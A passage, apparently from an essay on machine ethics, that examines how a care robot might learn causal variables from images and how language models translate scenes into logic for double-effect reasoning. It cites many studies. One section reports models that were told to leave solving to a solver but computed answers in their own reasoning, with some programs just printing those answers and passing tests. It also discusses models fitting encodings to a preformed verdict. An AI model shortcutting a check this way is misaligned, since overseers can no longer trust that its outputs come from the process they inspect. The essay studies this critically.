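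A single collection of images can't settle this. Suppose the tilt T and the position P vary independently, and both follow the same bell curve with an average of zero. Now define two new variables:

```
A = (T + P) / √2
B = (T − P) / √2
```

A and B are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and together they determine T and P, and so the image. A learner that finds A and B therefore explains the images exactly as well as one that finds T and P. If the causal variables affect one another, the learner could also replace them with the independent random influences behind them and conclude that nothing in the scene affects anything else.

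Researchers break such ties with extra data. They may collect several datasets and intervene on the hidden variables in some of them, for instance by propping the shelf at unusual angles. This changes the distribution of T but not P, while changing the distributions of both A and B, so a learner that seeks the explanation with the fewest changes will select T and P. Other methods use paired views that share some hidden variables, such as a photograph and a sensor reading from the same moment. Others use time sequences, in which earlier states affect later ones.

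### An identifiability theorem

A theorem about identifiability states which data and assumptions fix the hidden variables, and what they leave open. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, proved one that doesn't require the causal model or the mixing function to have any particular form, such as a linear one. It assumes that:

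- the learner knows the number of variables, n, and the true graph has no cycles;
- independent random influences act on the variables, and the variables have no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies;
- f and its inverse are smooth, so each image determines the value of every variable;
- the probability density of the variables is continuously differentiable and positive for every combination of values;
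- all the datasets share the same f and the same causal mechanisms, except where an intervention replaces one;
- for every variable there is a pair of datasets that come from two different interventions on that variable alone, and the learner knows which datasets form a pair but not which variable they target;
- each intervention cuts its target off from its usual causes, and the ratio of the two densities that a pair gives its target has a slope that is never zero.

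Suppose the learner finds variables Z and a graph G′ that meet the same assumptions and reproduce every dataset. Then, for some reordering π and some smooth invertible functions φ₁ to φₙ:

```
Z_π(i) = φ_i(V_i)                     for every i
V_i → V_j in the true graph    if and only if    Z_π(i) → Z_π(j) in G′
```

The main idea of the proof is to divide an image's probability density in one dataset of a pair by its density in the other. The two datasets differ only in the intervention on V_i, so everything else cancels and the ratio depends on V_i alone. Because the slope is never zero, the ratio always rises or always falls as V_i increases, so it is a rescaled copy of V_i.

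The learner still can't determine which variable is which or what scale each one has. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that no further interventional data could remove this ambiguity. Each causal link has the same strength in every solution, on one information-theoretic measure, but the learner can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention.

### Recovering only a block

Real interventions rarely affect only one variable. Pushing one joint of a robot arm, for example, also moves the others a little. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, prove a weaker result for interventions that affect several variables at once. If no variable outside the affected group causes one inside it, and the interventions change the group in enough different ways, the learner can recover the group as a *block*. The block contains all the information about the group's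 variables and none about the others, but it may mix the group's variables together.

The tests of both kinds of recovery used images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. With interventions on one joint at a time, the method estimated the joint angles with average squared errors between 0.015 and 0.217. This was roughly as accurate as a supervised system trained on about 6,500 poses with known angles, though the supervised system's errors fell to between 0.001 and 0.011 when it had labels for every pose. On continuous video, where several of the theorem's assumptions fail, a block accounted for 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the causal part of the training.

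### The optical device

Researchers usually test such methods on artificial data generated to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The experimenters control the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. These five inputs serve as the hidden variables, so the experimenters know the right answer.

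The task should be easy by the standards of the field. The pixels brighten almost in proportion to the lights, except where the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light according to a textbook law. Different inputs also produce different images, because reflections around the edge reveal each filter's angle. An ordinary supervised network could reliably recover all five inputs from the images. Gamella and colleagues then ran a representative method from each of three families five times.

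The *contrastive* method compares datasets from different interventions. Gamella and colleagues gave it 10,000 undisturbed images from the device and 10,000 for an intervention on each input. The main score was the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each recovered variable with a true one and averages the correlations, so that 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.285 on these real images and 0.891 on images from a simulator that they had built to imitate the device. The causal graphs it produced from the real images differed greatly between runs and had an average of 7.6 errors, compared with 2 for the simulated images.

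The *multiview* method extracts what different measurements have in common. It recovered the three colours from the images and the light sensors, but it couldn't recover the filter angles from the images and the angle sensors, even though those sensors report the angles almost directly. The part of the network that processed the images did not capture the angles. The results on simulated data were about as bad.

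*CITRIS*, the method for time sequences, even received a record of which input the experimenters had changed at each step. On real data, each recovered variable explained on average 9% of the variation in the input it was supposed to match, and on simulated data 12%. Some explained over 60% of the variation in an input they weren't supposed to match.

Gamella and colleagues attribute the contrastive method's failure to noise. The method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image, but the real light flickers and the camera adds errors. The method worked fairly well on data from the simulator, which had no such noise. Noise can't explain the failure of the other two methods, which also failed on the simulated data. Gamella and colleagues suspect that those methods failed through a combination of wrong assumptions and poor optimisation, but they can't rule out an unsuitable network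 design or too little data. They had searched widely for good settings, reproduced the original experiments and consulted some of the methods' inventors.

The test also has limits. The experimenters set the inputs themselves, so the causal links between the inputs were artificial, and the device can test only assumptions about the mixing function. They chose methods partly because working code was available. A method that passed might still fail elsewhere, so only failures are informative. But these failures are a bad sign for the care robot, which would work in a living room with far more than five variables and no controls for setting them directly.

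### Misleading scores and limited data

A method can score highly without separating the variables. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the field's scores on encoders they had built by hand, so they knew in advance what each should score. The mean correlation coefficient reached 0.97 for an encoder that blended variables when the true variables were strongly correlated. Another common score indicated perfect separation for an encoder that had lost nine of ten variables.

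A simple example shows the first problem. Let S be how hard the shelf hits the man and I how badly he is hurt, both on a standard scale, and suppose a learner outputs the blends S + ½I and I + ½S. If S and I are uncorrelated, each blend has a correlation of 0.89 with its main variable. If S and I have a correlation of 0.95, that figure rises to 0.99, even though the learner has blended them to the same degree. The 0.891 on simulated images from the optical device may also overstate how well the variables were separated, since those inputs were correlated too.

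Identifiability theorems also usually assume unlimited data. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) gives guarantees for finite samples. For every two variables, it requires one experiment that intervenes on the first but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Five experiments, plus one without interventions, are therefore enough for ten variables if each variable is targeted in a different pair of the five. However, the result also requires every pixel to be a weighted sum of the hidden variables, which isn't true of photographs of a man moving across a room.

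### Learning from a robot's own actions

A robot can create some of the variation it needs by acting. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) study networks that predict a representation of the next observation from the current one and the robot's action. They prove that such a network can recover each of *d* hidden variables, up to order and rescaling, if at least 2*d* + 1 actions change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. In simulations, the mean correlation coefficient rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty.

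A network could predict well without separating the causal variables. In one visual task, a competing network retained nearly all the information about the scene, scoring 0.989 out of 1, but its mean correlation coefficient was only 0.485 because it mixed the variables together. Liu and colleagues' own network recovered the causal graph less accurately than the variables, with a best F1 score of about 0.70 for finding the links.

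Acting is least useful for learning the variables that matter most here, those that describe harm to people. The care robot can learn about shelves by pushing them, but it can't push them onto people to find out when people get hurt. A simulator avoids this danger. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about three million simulated video frames, some of which show robots handling objects. The true variables are available for these frames, but that is because somebody designed the simulator around them.

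Another risk is that a robot learning from demonstrations will ignore side effects. *CausalWAM* (2026) describes a method that separates the hidden variables that caused a demonstrator's actions from "nuisance variables", which the robot can disregard. This is sensible for learning a skill, but a side effect that never influenced the demonstrators would count as a nuisance, and a double-effect reasoner has to know about side effects as well as intended effects.

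### A variable without a name

Even if a method recovered the right variables, a double-effect program would receive something like "Z₄ rises from 0.2 to 1.7 after the shove". The theorem doesn't establish that Z₄ is the man's injury, or even that a higher number means a worse injury, since φ may reverse the scale. Acartürk and colleagues faced this problem when they measured their method's errors. They trained it without labels, but used 1,000 samples with known angles to convert its outputs into angles.

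People could name the care robot's variables in the same way, by comparing Z₄ with some labelled images. They would also have to decide where on the scale an injury begins, and how bad that injury is compared with the child's. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that a name is a further claim that needs its own evidence. They were writing about features inside language models, where automatically written descriptions can score well even when the structure they describe is random.

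### Effects that always occur together

Naming is a manageable problem if the variables are separate to begin with. But two effects may always occur together, which leads to the following argument:

1. In all of the robot's data, a falling shelf hits a man exactly when he suffers an injury.
2. The images then depend on only one fact about him, so no learner can discover from them that there are two.
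3. A double-effect verdict may depend on having two, as in the loop case, where merging the hit with the death changed what the bystander intended.
4. So the robot can't learn the variables it needs from perception.

The theorem doesn't refute this argument, because its assumptions exclude the situation the argument describes. It assumes a positive density for every combination of values, so it must be possible for the shelf to hit a man hard without injuring him, and for a man to be injured without being hit by anything. The theorem also requires interventions that change the injury without changing the blow. Lee and colleagues' condition on pairs of experiments is similar. None of these guarantees applies when two variables never vary separately.

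The second step needs a direct proof, because a theorem's failure to apply doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. If Injured always equals Struck, then f(Struck, Injured) equals f(Struck, Struck), which is a function of Struck alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make the same point about text, where a method can't recover sentiment or topic separately if the two always change together in the data.

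The argument's first step is doubtful. Video contains injuries without a blow in progress, because a man stays injured after someone lifts the shelf off him. It also contains blows that glance off without injuring anyone, and sofas that stop a shelf without any injury. From enough varied examples like these, a robot could learn that a body in the way stops the shelf and that an injury by itself does not. The argument therefore shows that certain data are inadequate, not that learning from perception must fail.

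Even so, the difficulty remains in weaker forms. The theorem requires the image to determine every variable, but a hidden fracture may leave no visible trace. As Liu and colleagues removed more of what their network could observe, its mean correlation coefficient fell from 0.958 to 0.531.

Interventions that only change how a variable responds to its causes, without cutting it off from them, create another problem. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that such interventions can be enough to recover the whole graph for causal models with a certain kind of noise. But each recovered variable may still mix the true variable with its *surrounding parents*, the direct causes that also directly cause everything it causes. On the blocking reading of the shelf case, Injured causes nothing further in the model,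 so Struck automatically counts as one of its surrounding parents. The robot could then recover Struck cleanly, while its variable for Injured still mixed the injury with the blow.

Some effects always occur together. On FitzPatrick's account, being blown to pieces constitutes being killed, and no ordinary data would contain one without the other. Counting two effects as too close to separate whenever a learner leaves them in one block would have the same fault as the test of what a person can imagine, because the result would depend on experience. For example, practice with padded dummies might let a robot separate the blow from the injury without changing its reason for shoving the man.

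### Several valid levels of description

Perhaps the robot doesn't need to split the block. Scientists describe a gas by its temperature as well as by the motion of its molecules, and both descriptions are correct. The theory of *causal abstraction* states when a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one. Roughly, intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the coarse model:

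```
translate(result of I in the detailed model)
        =  result of translate(I) in the coarse model
```

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that each learned block of numbers corresponds to one higher-level concept and that interventions set whole blocks. They prove that a learner can rearrange the numbers inside a block in any reversible way without changing the concept's causal meaning, as long as the translation from block to concept changes to match. A rearrangement that mixes different blocks fails to preserve the causal meaning of at least one possible concept. A robot that can't separate the blow from the injury within a block could therefore still use the whole block reliably.

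However, this doesn't determine what concept the block should stand for. Zaghw and colleagues say that people choose the concepts. In the blocking reading, the child is safe only if the shelf strikes the man. We can merge Struck and Injured into a single true-or-false variable B, with ChildHit = 1 − B. If interventions can produce every combination of Struck and Injured, B has to be 1 when the shelf hits the man without injuring him, because the child is then safe, and 0 when he is injured without being in the shelf's path. So B must mean "struck", and the abstraction condition rules out "injured" and "struck and injured".

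*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) discusses this kind of error, in which a coarse variable gives the same value to states that have different effects. But if the robot considers only interventions in which the blow and the injury always occur together, all three meanings count as valid. Which descriptions are valid therefore depends partly on which interventions someone allows.

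The condition also permits a model that leaves the injury out. No other variable depends on Injured, so deleting it leaves the causal relations among Shove, Struck and ChildHit correct. A double-effect program using this model would not classify any effect of the shove as bad unless someone had given the blow itself a negative value. The model that includes Injured is equally valid, and causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer it.

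Some methods do select a level, but they need a further criterion. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) defines the best abstraction relative to a chosen outcome. If the outcome is the child's safety, the abstraction should keep the blow and discard the injury. If it is the man's health, the abstraction should keep the injury. In their paper on scores, Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage obey two physical laws. Either all four quantities or just two can describe the circuit correctly. They conclude that the right level depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation.

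Double-effect reasoning requires knowing who gets hurt and how, so a designer has a reason to insist on a variable for the injury. Labelling it is probably the most dependable way to get one. An ordinary supervised network succeeded on the optical device where the three causal methods failed, and a similar network could learn Struck and Injured from labelled images that include glancing blows and padded falls. The labels would also name the variables, but the designer would have chosen both before the robot saw the room.

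## Language models as translators from situations to formal descriptions

People wrote the encodings for the double-effect programs described earlier, but a language model can now draft one from a written account of a scene. Computer scientists call this *autoformalization*, a term that originally meant translating ordinary mathematical writing into a language that a proof checker can read. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers and describes similar work in logic, planning and knowledge representation, often under other names. The target languages it lists include the event calculus and PDDL, the standard language for planning problems.

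### Translating the shelf case

The usual system divides the work between a language model and a *solver*, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules:

1. The model reads the text and writes an encoding.
2. The solver tries to run it. If it can't, it returns an error message.
3. The model uses the message to correct the encoding, and the solver tries again, up to a set number of times.
4. Once the encoding runs, the solver derives the answer.

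Suppose the text is "The robot shoves the man out of its way, injuring him. It then catches the shelf before it hits the child." A model could translate it into the event calculus like this:

```
1  "The robot shoves the man"    Happens(Shove, 1)
2  "out of its way,"             Initiates(Shove, WayClear, t)
3  "injuring him."               Initiates(Shove, ManInjured, t)
4  "It then catches the shelf"   Happens(Catch, 2)
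5  (implied)                     Initiates(Catch, ShelfHeld, t)
                                     ←  HoldsAt(WayClear, t)
6  "before it hits the child."   Happens(ShelfDue, 3)
7  (implied)                     Initiates(ShelfDue, ChildHit, t)
                                     ←  not HoldsAt(ShelfHeld, t)
```

ShelfDue is the moment when the shelf would reach the child. The solver derives that the way is clear at time 2 and that the robot holds the shelf at time 3, so the shelf doesn't hit the child. Without line 1, the catch has no effect and the shelf hits the child. No other line depends on ManInjured, so the injury is a side effect.

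The two sentences contain only part of this information. They give the order of events but no times. Line 5 relies on the phrase "out of its way", which implies that the man was blocking the robot, and line 7 relies on general knowledge about falling shelves. A language model can fill such gaps for scenes that no programmer prepared, but it can also make mistakes.

*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) leaves more of this to a second program, a rule learner. A language model translates short stories, and the learner works out the general rules behind them, using the event calculus as background knowledge for some tasks. The method failed on stories about where people and objects were and who had what, because there were too many candidate rules for the learner to list in a reasonable time. The shelf case also depends on where people and objects are.

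### Errors of syntax, fidelity and level

A translation can go wrong in three ways. A *syntax error* breaks the rules of the formal language, for example by leaving the time out of HoldsAt(WayClear, t). The solver rejects the encoding, and the model can usually fix the error.

A *fidelity error* is valid but misrepresents the scene. Suppose the model replaces line 3 with these two lines:

```
Happens(ManFalls, 2)
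Initiates(ManFalls, ManInjured, t)
```

The solver runs these lines without an error message, and they give the events in the right order and the right final facts. But the fall no longer depends on the shove, so the man falls even if the robot stands still. He is injured in both cases, so a program that compares shoving with doing nothing would classify the shove as harmless.

A *level error* is accurate but too coarse or too fine for the purpose:

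```
Happens(Rescue, 1)
Initiates(Rescue, ChildSafe, t)
Initiates(Rescue, ManInjured, t)
```

All the lines are true on both the reading that clears the act and the reading that blocks it, so no program could tell from them whether the harm was a means.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give a less dramatic example. We can encode "Every student passed some exam" as a relation between students and exams, as a single property called PassedSomeExam, or with a further variable for grades. All three are correct, but the single property can't record which exam a student passed. Brunello and colleagues report that no existing work directly evaluates the choice of vocabulary. Researchers instead treat a correct formula as evidence that its vocabulary was adequate. This gap is serious for double effect because merging two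 variables into one changed what the bystander in the loop case intended.

### Current success rates

Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, report separately how often translations run and how often they lead to the right answer. They used logic questions from an American law school entrance test. For each question, a model drafts a plan in plain English, listing the people or objects, the variables and the constraints, and then writes a program from the plan. The system repairs programs that don't run and keeps only those under which exactly one answer option is correct. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

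| Model | Attempts per question | Questions with a usable program | Correct answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 43.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 91.7% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 99.5% | 94.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 10 | 99.1% | 96.3% |

With 20 attempts, GPT-4 answered 78.4% of all the questions correctly when the system discarded faulty programs, compared with 45.1% when it kept every program that ran.

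This filter would not help much with the shelf case. It works because each test question has exactly one right option, so a program that allows two must be wrong. The clearing reading and the blocking reading can each be encoded without contradiction, and each encoding gives a single verdict. The filter would keep both, and the vote would pick whichever reading the model happened to write more often.

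The right-hand column also overstates how many encodings were faithful. As Brunello and colleagues point out, incorrect formulas can still lead to the right conclusion. This would happen more easily with double effect, which has only two possible verdicts, permissible and impermissible.

A common fidelity error is to give one thing two symbols, such as one for "student" and another for "the pupil". In a double-effect encoding, this could make the 2017 program's deletion test miss a means. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reworded logic problems without changing their meaning. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points on average when they used synonyms, and by about 27 when they used pronouns or indirect descriptions, mainly because of this error. A fairly simple repair consistently improved accuracy. Models first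 listed all the expressions for each thing in a table, then gave each row one symbol. GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones may lose less accuracy.

### What a proof checker can't test

Language models now write long proofs that proof checkers accept, so producing valid formal text is less of an obstacle than it was. But a checker tests only whether a conclusion follows from the premises as written, not whether the premises describe the situation correctly. Mensfelt and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a translation keeps the original's meaning from whether it passes a test that a computer can run. Mathematicians have agreed definitions to translate into, but someone would have to choose definitions for terms like "shove" or "in the way".

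The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5 suggest that the difficulty has largely moved from syntax to fidelity, since nearly all of their remaining errors came from programs that ran. Syntax errors still occur, but the system detects them. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), three recent open-weight models wrote 2,000 programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block stacking, and only 1,791 ran. Many of the failures came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which called functions that the solver's library doesn't contain.

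One response is to have other models check the translation. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tried this with the European Union's data protection law in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*. One model wrote a scenario, a formal version of the relevant rule and a list of facts. Four others scored the scenario, the format, the logic and the law, and the first model revised its work until their average score passed 70 out of 100. Of the 400 samples that passed, people selected 120 that looked clear, and a legal expert reviewed their assessments.

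Some of these encodings still misrepresented the law. In one scenario, a steel company hires a health provider to assess its workers, then asks for their anxiety scores and medication records to help with staffing. The law lets the provider process this data for occupational medicine, but that doesn't permit the company to use it for staffing. The encoding treated the whole health programme as one unit, so the provider's permission also covered the company.

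This was a level error with a harmful result. The rule ran and was internally consistent, but it had no separate variable for who was using the data. Nguyen and colleagues say that automated checks don't reliably catch such errors. They also found that models had trouble with violations in which someone fails to do something, partly because the encoding has to include the absence as a fact. Likewise, an encoding of a robot that stands by while a shelf falls has to include the fact that the robot didn't act.

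### Rules that a person reviews

*Principles2Plan* keeps a person involved at each stage. The user uploads a planning problem in PDDL, describes the starting situation and any assumptions, and names general principles such as beneficence or privacy. A language model proposes rules for that problem and explains each one. The user can add, delete or rewrite rules, and rates the importance of each morally good or bad feature, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5. The model then turns the rules into code, which the user also checks. Finally, a planner produces one plan with the rules and one without, and the user compares them.

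The method is only moderately reliable. In an earlier evaluation with a version of DeepSeek-R1, it generated code successfully 82.2% of the time. The designers acknowledge that the system may need more human intervention in its current form. They also assume that users can read PDDL, though they admit this is unlikely for the experts they have in mind. Even users who can read it might miss an error like the one in Dennis and Fisher's smart home.

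The rules end up as penalties on actions, which don't suit double effect well. Suppose the user assigns a penalty to injuring a bystander and a larger one to failing to protect the child. The planner will then choose the shove on both readings, because the injury carries the same penalty whether it is a means or a side effect. Someone would have to write a further rule to distinguish the two.

### A consistency check on moral dilemmas

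De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used a solver to check encodings of moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A language model found each dilemma and wrote a premise P, describing the situation, and two competing duties, D1 and D2. A constraint solver called Z3, which looks for a way to make a set of statements true together, then tested three things:

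```
P and D1           can both be true
P and D2           can both be true
P and D1 and D2    cannot all be true
```

If an encoding passes the check, the agent can fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. In a separate batch of 130 model-invented dilemmas, 101 passed. In 20 of the 29 that failed, the agent could fulfil both duties. Seven of those 20 had an empty premise, which means the model hadn't encoded the situation that was supposed to create the conflict.

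Here is how the shelf case might look in the same form:

```
P:   if the child is safe, the robot shoved the man
     if the robot shoved the man, he is injured
D1:  the man is not injured
D2:  the child is safe
```

This encoding passes all three tests. But both lines of P are true on the clearing reading and the blocking reading, so the check can't distinguish an injury that is a side effect from one that is part of the means. If the robot could pull the man gently aside by the arm, there would be no real dilemma, but the encoding would still pass if the model had left out that option.

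De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the encoding, not the story, and that the encoding can't express that one duty outweighs another. The fourth condition of double effect requires such a comparison.

### Whether models track means and side effects

To write causal descriptions for double-effect reasoning, language models must be able to tell a means from a side effect. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces OffTheRails, a set of stories for testing whether this difference affects moral judgments. It has 400 items, with eight versions of each of 50 scenarios. The versions vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to act. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park, which temporarily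 deprives residents of it.

They tested ten of the scenarios, all with mild harms, on 100 people and on GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the harm was a necessary means, both people and models rated the act as less permissible and were more inclined to say that the agent intended the harm. Among people, whether the harm was avoidable had a larger effect.

The result is weaker evidence of causal understanding than it seems. In the printed examples where the harm is a means, the story includes the phrase "As a means to", so a model could respond to those words without working out what depends on what. When GPT-4 helped to write the stories, it couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart, so Fränken and colleagues had to generate the two versions separately and have a person supervise that stage.

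Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, took 62 moral stories that researchers had written by hand for psychology papers. They asked 25 people about each story and sorted the answers into yes, no and ambiguous. GPT-4 agreed with people more often than any other model did, but only 41.9% of the time. Models and people also gave different weights to factors such as whether the harm was a means.

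These results are out of date, because current models are far more capable. The tests also measured moral ratings, while a double-effect reasoner needs a causal description. A more informative test would give a current model stories that never use words like "means", have it write a causal model of each story, and then intervene on the harm in each causal model to see whether the good effect still follows.

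### From an image to a planning problem

The care robot starts with images, and nobody has written a story for it. A vision-language model could write the description directly from a camera image. PDDL shows which parts an image can supply, because it divides a description into two files. The *problem file* contains the starting facts and the goal. The *domain file* contains the possible actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. For the clearing reading, the files might include:

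```
Problem file
  (:init  (beside man shelf)  (near child shelf)  (tipping shelf))
  (:goal  (safe child))

Domain file
  (:action shove-man
     :effect  (and (way-clear) (injured man)))
```

The model can reasonably take the starting facts from an image, though it may get some of the relations wrong, as the video systems did. The goal comes from the robot's task. The model has to predict the effects of the shove from what it has learned about shoves, shelves and people.

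For the blocking reading, the effect would include (under man shelf) instead of (way-clear), but the problem file could stay the same. Mensfelt and colleagues report that some systems that translate text into PDDL write both files, while others fill in only fragments, such as the goal. If a system writes only the problem file, whoever writes the domain file must specify the effects of shoving.

### "Shoved aside" and "used as a shield"

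If one model describes the scene in words and another translates the words into logic, the choice of verb may decide the encoding:

```
"shoves the man aside"               "uses the man as a shield"
Initiates(Shove, WayClear, t)        Initiates(Shove, ManUnderShelf, t)
Initiates(ShelfDue, ChildHit, t)     Initiates(ShelfDue, ChildHit, t)
  ←  not HoldsAt(ShelfHeld, t)         ←  not HoldsAt(ManUnderShelf, t)
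```

The two phrases mean different things, so a good translator should encode them differently if the words are accurate. But a witness may choose "shield" because they disapprove of the shove, a bias like the one Knobe found, and the translator would then encode a causal link based on that disapproval.

Li and colleagues' rewordings kept the meaning of each problem the same, so they don't measure the effect of loaded words. Two other papers show that the tone of a text can affect models' moral judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that positive emotions raised models' ratings of how acceptable acts were, and negative emotions lowered them. On one set of questions, this reversed a model's ranking of a reasonable and an unreasonable claim in up to 20% of cases. More capable models were less susceptible. *Are Language Models Sensitive to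 Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that morally irrelevant negative text led models to choose rule-breaking actions more often and generally made them judge other people's behaviour more harshly.

A model that is consistent in other ways may still adopt the framing it is given. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue well about their dilemmas. After training, reversing the order of the options in difficult cases changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But the model also became more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem. A translator that passed a consistency test could therefore still adopt the witness's word "shield".

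All this is indirect evidence about encodings. An experimenter could test them directly by giving a model the same measurements of the room and the same plan for the robot, enough to establish the clearing reading, and then adding a witness's sentence with one phrase or the other. If the causal lines changed, the model would be translating the witness's attitude. (Changing the facts along with the phrase would spoil the test, because the encoding ought to change then.)

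### Whether the translation already contains the verdict

This leads to the more general objection that the language model has already made the moral judgment by the time the solver receives the encoding. The solver may have to search a huge number of combinations in a scheduling puzzle, but it has very little to do in the shelf case. Once the model has written that the child's safety depends on the man's being under the shelf, the means condition fails almost immediately. A model that had already reached a verdict against the shove could write the lines that forbid it, which would be an automated version of what Delaney called backsolving.

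Amonkar and colleagues found something similar in their puzzles. In 85% of cases, the model began working out the answer in the reasoning it wrote before its program, although it had been told to leave that to the solver. Most of the programs then computed the answer afresh, but about 9% reused the model's answer or some of the decisions behind it. When the model's answer was wrong, 19 programs simply printed it, whereas 32% of the programs that did their own search still reached the right one. When the model's answer was right, all 26 programs that just printed it passed the usual tests, so those tests couldn't detect the shortcut.

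The 9% figure comes from puzzles, which have right answers and no moral content, so it isn't an estimate for ethical cases. The rate could be higher in ethical cases, because a model may have strong views about pushing people but no preference about how a scheduling puzzle turns out. The study also couldn't include the leading closed models, because their developers provide at most a summary of the models' reasoning.

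Telling models not to solve the puzzles reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the data worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and gave the real values only to the finished program. This cut the amount of text that models devoted to solving by 97%, with no loss of accuracy.

A double-effect system could borrow this idea by asking a model to describe how Person1, Person2 and Object1 affect one another, without revealing which of them is a child or which effects count as bad. The system could add the values afterwards. This would make it harder for the model to fit the causal links to a verdict. However, the model would still need the information that Object1 is heavy and that people are soft, and it could probably infer the rest.

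Even if the objection is largely right, the encoding is useful because people can inspect and change it. It doesn't make strong models more accurate. Kimi-K2.5 answered 95.7% of the law school questions correctly by reasoning in words, and 95.4% with Ni and colleagues' programs. But a solver's verdict follows from the lines it received, whereas the principle GPT-5.2 gave to explain its choice in the car dilemma didn't account for its behaviour. If two people disagree about the shove, they can change line 5, run the solver again, and find out whether their disagreement about the shelf makes any difference.

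Inspection works only if the reviewer can check the lines against the facts. A reviewer can see that line 5 assumes the robot can hold the shelf, but has to look up the shelf's weight and the limits of the robot's arms to verify this.

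## Deciding when the description itself is uncertain

Someone reviewing an encoding afterward can look up what the shelf weighs and how much the robot's arms can hold. But the robot has to act within a second or so, and may know only that one encoding is more likely than the other.

### Facts, outcomes and causal structure

The robot can be uncertain about three kinds of thing:

- *facts*, such as whether the shelf is falling or only leaning;
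- *outcomes*, such as whether the shove will break the man's arm or just bruise it;
- *causal structure*, meaning whether the child will be safe because the way is clear or because the shelf hits the man.

The standard method in decision theory for uncertain facts and outcomes is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add the products. Suppose the child's safety is again worth +10 and the man's injury −4. If the shelf has an 80% chance of falling, the shove is worth 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4. A double-effect program could use this figure to check the doctrine's fourth condition, which weighs harm against benefit.

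Averaging doesn't settle uncertainty about structure. If the shelf is certain to fall, the shove is worth 6 on both the clearing and the blocking reading, so its average value is 6 however likely each reading is. But the doctrine can permit the clearing shove and forbids the blocking one. The robot has to either shove or not, even if the shove is 70% likely to be permissible.

Uncertainty about structure often comes from not knowing a fact, such as where the man will land. A programmer could add a variable for his landing place, leaving the robot uncertain only about the variable's value. That makes the uncertainty easier to write down, but the verdict is still yes for some values and no for others.

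### Three rules for the shelf case

Suppose the robot gives the clearing reading a probability of 0.7 and the blocking reading 0.3. It could follow one of three rules:

- *Likelier reading:* assume that the more probable reading is true. The robot shoves.
- *Limit:* don't shove if the chance of a harmful means exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 10%, the robot stands still.
- *Weighing:* give the wrong of using the man as a means a weight W, multiply it by its probability, and shove only if the net benefit is greater. If W is 30, the wrong counts for 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is more than 6, so the robot stands still. If W is 15, it counts for 4.5 and the robot shoves.

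The table uses a limit of 10% and a W of 30.

| Case | Chance of a harmful means | Net benefit | Likelier reading | Limit | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 30% | 6 | Shove | Stand still | Stand still |
| Five children | 30% | 46 | Shove | Stand still | Shove |
| One child in less danger, clearer view | 5% | 1 | Shove | Shove | Stand still |
| Five children, worse view | 60% | 46 | Stand still | Stand still | Shove |

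The limit ignores how much good the shove would do, so the robot would stand still even if fifty children were in danger. Weighing considers that good but gives up the absolute ban. With five children, the benefit of 46 is greater than W, so the robot would shove even if it were certain that the man's body was the means. That may suit the looser, secular version of the doctrine, but not the traditional Catholic one.

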